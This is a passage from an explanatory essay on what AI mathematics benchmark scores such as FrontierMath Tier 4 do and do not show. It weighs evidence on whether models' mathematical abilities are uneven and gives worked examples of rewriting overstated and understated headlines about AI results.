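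In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham argues that it is safer to infer that a system that does well on a benchmark can do similar tasks, unless someone has cheated. A high score on GPQA Diamond means the system can answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions, and a reader has to judge separately how much that would help a working scientist. His colleague Tom Adamczewski objects that it is hard to say which tasks count as similar. Adamczewski would have predicted in 2020 that a system that could answer such questions would have far larger effects on the economy than he later saw.

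The tasks similar to those in Tier 4 are new, precisely stated problems that have a checkable answer and that an expert already knows how to solve. Tier 4 doesn't test choosing a problem or proving a theorem whose truth is in doubt, so a claim about either needs other evidence.

### Will mathematical ability stay uneven?

What a score shows about other mathematical abilities also depends on whether those abilities tend to occur together. In people they mostly do, at least enough for exams to be useful. In Epoch AI's January 2026 interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt argued that this assumption fails for AI systems. A person who doesn't know an intermediate result has to realise that it might exist and then prove it or find it, which takes a lot of reasoning, whereas a model that has absorbed the literature already contains it. A question that tests a person's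 reasoning therefore mainly tests the model's knowledge. Litt thought that anyone who matched the models' FrontierMath scores would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models were not.

Each FrontierMath problem has ratings for the background it needs, the amount of careful work involved, and creativity. Epoch AI found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and work, but its results did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. This fits Litt's account, in which knowledge had replaced the creative step. The finding would also fit a model that was creative enough for every problem in the set, or ratings too unreliable to show anything.

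Litt also saw differences between branches of mathematics. Models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where code can search for counterexamples. They were weak in algebraic geometry, where they mostly looked for a related result in the literature and added a step or two.

The opposing view is that different mathematical skills improve together, so a high score on one test is good evidence about the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. If skills were largely separate, the second figure should be much lower than the first. But Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because newer models do better at nearly everything. The correlations may be weaker among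 models released around the same time, just as height and vocabulary are much less closely related among ten-year-olds than among schoolchildren of all ages.

Models also tend to solve the same problems. By October 2025, Epoch AI had seen models solve 165 FrontierMath problems, 140 of them in at least two of six groups of runs, which covered models from several developers. Most of the other 25 were solved only by ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web. When GPT-5.2 Pro set its Tier 4 record, it solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved, and four that they had not.

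This overlap is weaker evidence for the second view than it looks. It shows that the models resemble one another, but that could be because they share the same gaps. Litt also noticed the overlap and took it as a sign that there were only three or four strong models, which varied much less than mathematicians do. He suggested thinking of a model as one mathematician, with particular strengths and weaknesses.

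Epoch AI's mathematics index, the Math-ECI, combines benchmarks into one number, so it doesn't show differences between branches of mathematics, but it can be compared with Epoch AI's general and software engineering indices. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics, 166 overall and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead on software. According to Epoch AI, earlier Claude models also scored lower in mathematics than their general level would suggest, though the gap was within a point by Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The leading models are so close overall that even moderate unevenness between subjects decides which one leads in a given subject.

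Some of what Litt said in January has held up poorly. He predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium Prize problem on its own within ten years. By October, Mint had reported that an OpenAI model had solved one, although other descriptions of that Navier–Stokes result limit it to fluids under an external force. In March 2025, Litt had also bet at three to one that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), published a few weeks after the interview, he writes that he now expects to lose that bet.

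He could lose the bet and still be right that AI's mathematical ability is uneven. He had already called the bet a very poor proxy for whether AI outperforms people across mathematics, since a mathematician who writes a top paper every year still can't prove the theorems that colleagues in other fields prove. An AI system could also write a top paper every year and remain uneven.

The ten open problems that OpenAI announced in August 2026 are better evidence against him. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that they ranged over sphere packing, group theory, von Neumann algebras, computational complexity and graph theory, among other fields. But a list of successes cannot rule out gaps. OpenAI did not say which problems its model had failed to solve, and those might have come mostly from a few branches of mathematics.

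Several kinds of evidence could settle the disagreement:

- **Results by branch.** An evaluator could give one system the same budget on problems from many branches, matched for how long specialists in each branch needed. Large differences that persisted from one generation of models to the next would support Litt. Tier 4 can no longer supply this evidence, because the best systems miss almost nothing.
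- **Correlations among models of the same age.** If scores on different mathematics tests were still closely related among models released within a few months of one another, the general rise over time could not be the explanation.
- **New objects.** Litt doubts that a model can get to know a concept invented after its training, as a mathematician does by playing with examples. A test could supply a new definition and ask for results about it.
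- **New techniques.** Litt suggests waiting about five years to see how many further results build on the ideas in a proof.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes an early result of the last kind. A week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, mathematicians adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems only recombine what they have read, though one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to assume that skills improve together from one generation of models to the next but remain uneven within any one model, and to name the branch of mathematics that a result comes from.

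### Putting the claim together

It helps to start with a verb for what the system did, add the other details around it, and leave any adjective until last. The verb should match what the system got credit for, such as "gave the right final answer", "wrote a proof that referees passed" or "wrote a proof that Lean accepted". "Solved" is fine as shorthand once the reader knows which of these it means.

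| Detail to include | If the source doesn't give it |
|---|---|
| The system, its effort setting and its harness | Don't rank the system against others |
| The test and its version | Don't compare the score with older ones |
| The number of problems, the attempts at each, and how the final answer was chosen | Say that the number of attempts is unknown, and don't call the system reliable |
| The 95% interval | Calculate it from the number of problems, or make nothing of small leads |
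| Who ran the test | Attribute the score to whoever published it |
| The people compared, and their time and tools | Leave out "expert-level", "better than" and "superhuman" |

When a detail is missing, only the part of the claim that depends on it is unsupported. For example, a developer's score with no human baseline can still support a claim of progress over the developer's previous model, if both models were tested under the same conditions. A headline can leave out details, but it should not contradict them.

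Writers can use expert opinion to fill a gap in the evidence if they present it as opinion. The mathematician Abhishek Saha, quoted by The Decoder, considers the leading models "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student" in his own area. He names the comparison group and limits the claim to one branch of mathematics, but it is still an impression, since no students took a test.

### Three headlines that claim too much

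**"97.6% on research mathematics, so superhuman."** OpenAI's own version of this claim was that Astra "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score", which at least names the test. A supported version would be:

> In a test by Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort gave the right final answer to 40 of the 41 private problems in version 2 of FrontierMath Tier 4. This suggests a success rate of about 87% to 99.6% on similar problems. No one has published a human score on these problems.

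OpenAI got the same score, but Epoch AI's run is better to cite because a third party did it at a stated effort setting. "Research mathematics" becomes "the right final answer" because nobody graded the arguments and people had already solved every problem. "Superhuman" is dropped because there is no human score. A writer who wants to keep a comparison with people could cite Epoch AI's judgement, in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, that AI systems know vastly more than even the most erudite mathematician. That claim is about knowledge and doesn't depend on the 97.6%.

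**"AI beats teams of mathematicians."** The evidence for this is the 2025 competition at MIT. Ho and colleagues say o4-mini outperformed "the average team", which is literally true, but the headline leaves out "average" and the size of the lead.

> In a 2025 comparison by Epoch AI, o4-mini solved 5 of 23 selected FrontierMath problems with one attempt at each. Eight teams of students and mathematicians solved an average of 4.4, and 8 of the problems were solved by at least one team. The difference between 5 and 4.4 is too small to show whether o4-mini or the average team was better.

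The writer has to remove "beats" from the headline because the lead was less than one problem, and replace "AI" with the name of the model, which is now well over a year old. Newer systems would probably do much better, but the writer can't claim that in the headline until someone tests them on the same 23 problems.

Live Science's headline *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* went further than the evidence supports. During that weekend in Berkeley, the mathematicians did find ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. "Mathematicians struggled to find problems that o4-mini could not solve" would have been accurate and still interesting.

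**"AI solves a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades."** This claim can be true, but how long a problem has been open is a poor measure of how hard people tried to solve it. Litt told Epoch AI that for many problems only about ten people know what the words in the statement mean, so an easy problem can stay open because nobody has had the time to work on it. He mentioned that a 1996 paper posing one of the Erdős problems had only 14 citations, many of them probably for other problems in the paper. Evidence of effort, such as published partial results, is more useful than the problem's age.

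The headline also leaves out the failures, the cost and any human help. Erdős's problem about sets of numbers with distinct sums has all of this evidence:

> GPT-6 Astra, working without human help in Epoch AI's harness, disproved a 1931 conjecture of Paul Erdős in two of four attempts, and Lean accepted both proofs. Each proof cost more than the benchmark's limit of $300 per problem. Within that limit, Astra solved two of the 68 open conjectures.

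"Defeated mathematicians" could stay here, since people had published partial results on the problem without settling it. It is also fair for the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946, but not for every result in a large release. Mint wrote that OpenAI's model had solved "several hundred more open problems", though some of OpenAI's 372 groups of results were only partial progress.

### A headline that claims too little

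"AI still fails a school maths question, so it is below expert level" has the opposite fault. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Burnham describes the question as something of a trick, probably an accidental one, and people get it wrong too. Some models also wrongly suggest walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned.

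Reporting only one striking failure misleads in the same way as reporting only successes. By the Wilson interval used for Astra's score, a model that fails a single question could have a true success rate anywhere from 0% to 79% on similar questions. Repeating the question could show only that the model reliably fails that one. To compare the model with experts, an evaluator would also have to give them the question. Burnham cites one attempt to measure such mistakes systematically, SimpleBench, on which models had risen close to the average human score.

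One failed test can also understate what a system can do on hard problems. When Epoch AI first tried GPT-5.4 Pro on its collection of unsolved problems, the model solved none. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users then got it to solve one. Epoch AI also found that models from Google and Anthropic could solve the same problem at least some of the time.

Such failures do refute any claim that a system never makes elementary mistakes. Burnham suspects that they matter little in longer tasks, where a system has a chance to notice the error. They matter more if someone can trigger them on purpose, as people did with KataGo's weakness in Go. A supported version of the headline would be:

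> GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets one misleading school-level question wrong, as people also do.
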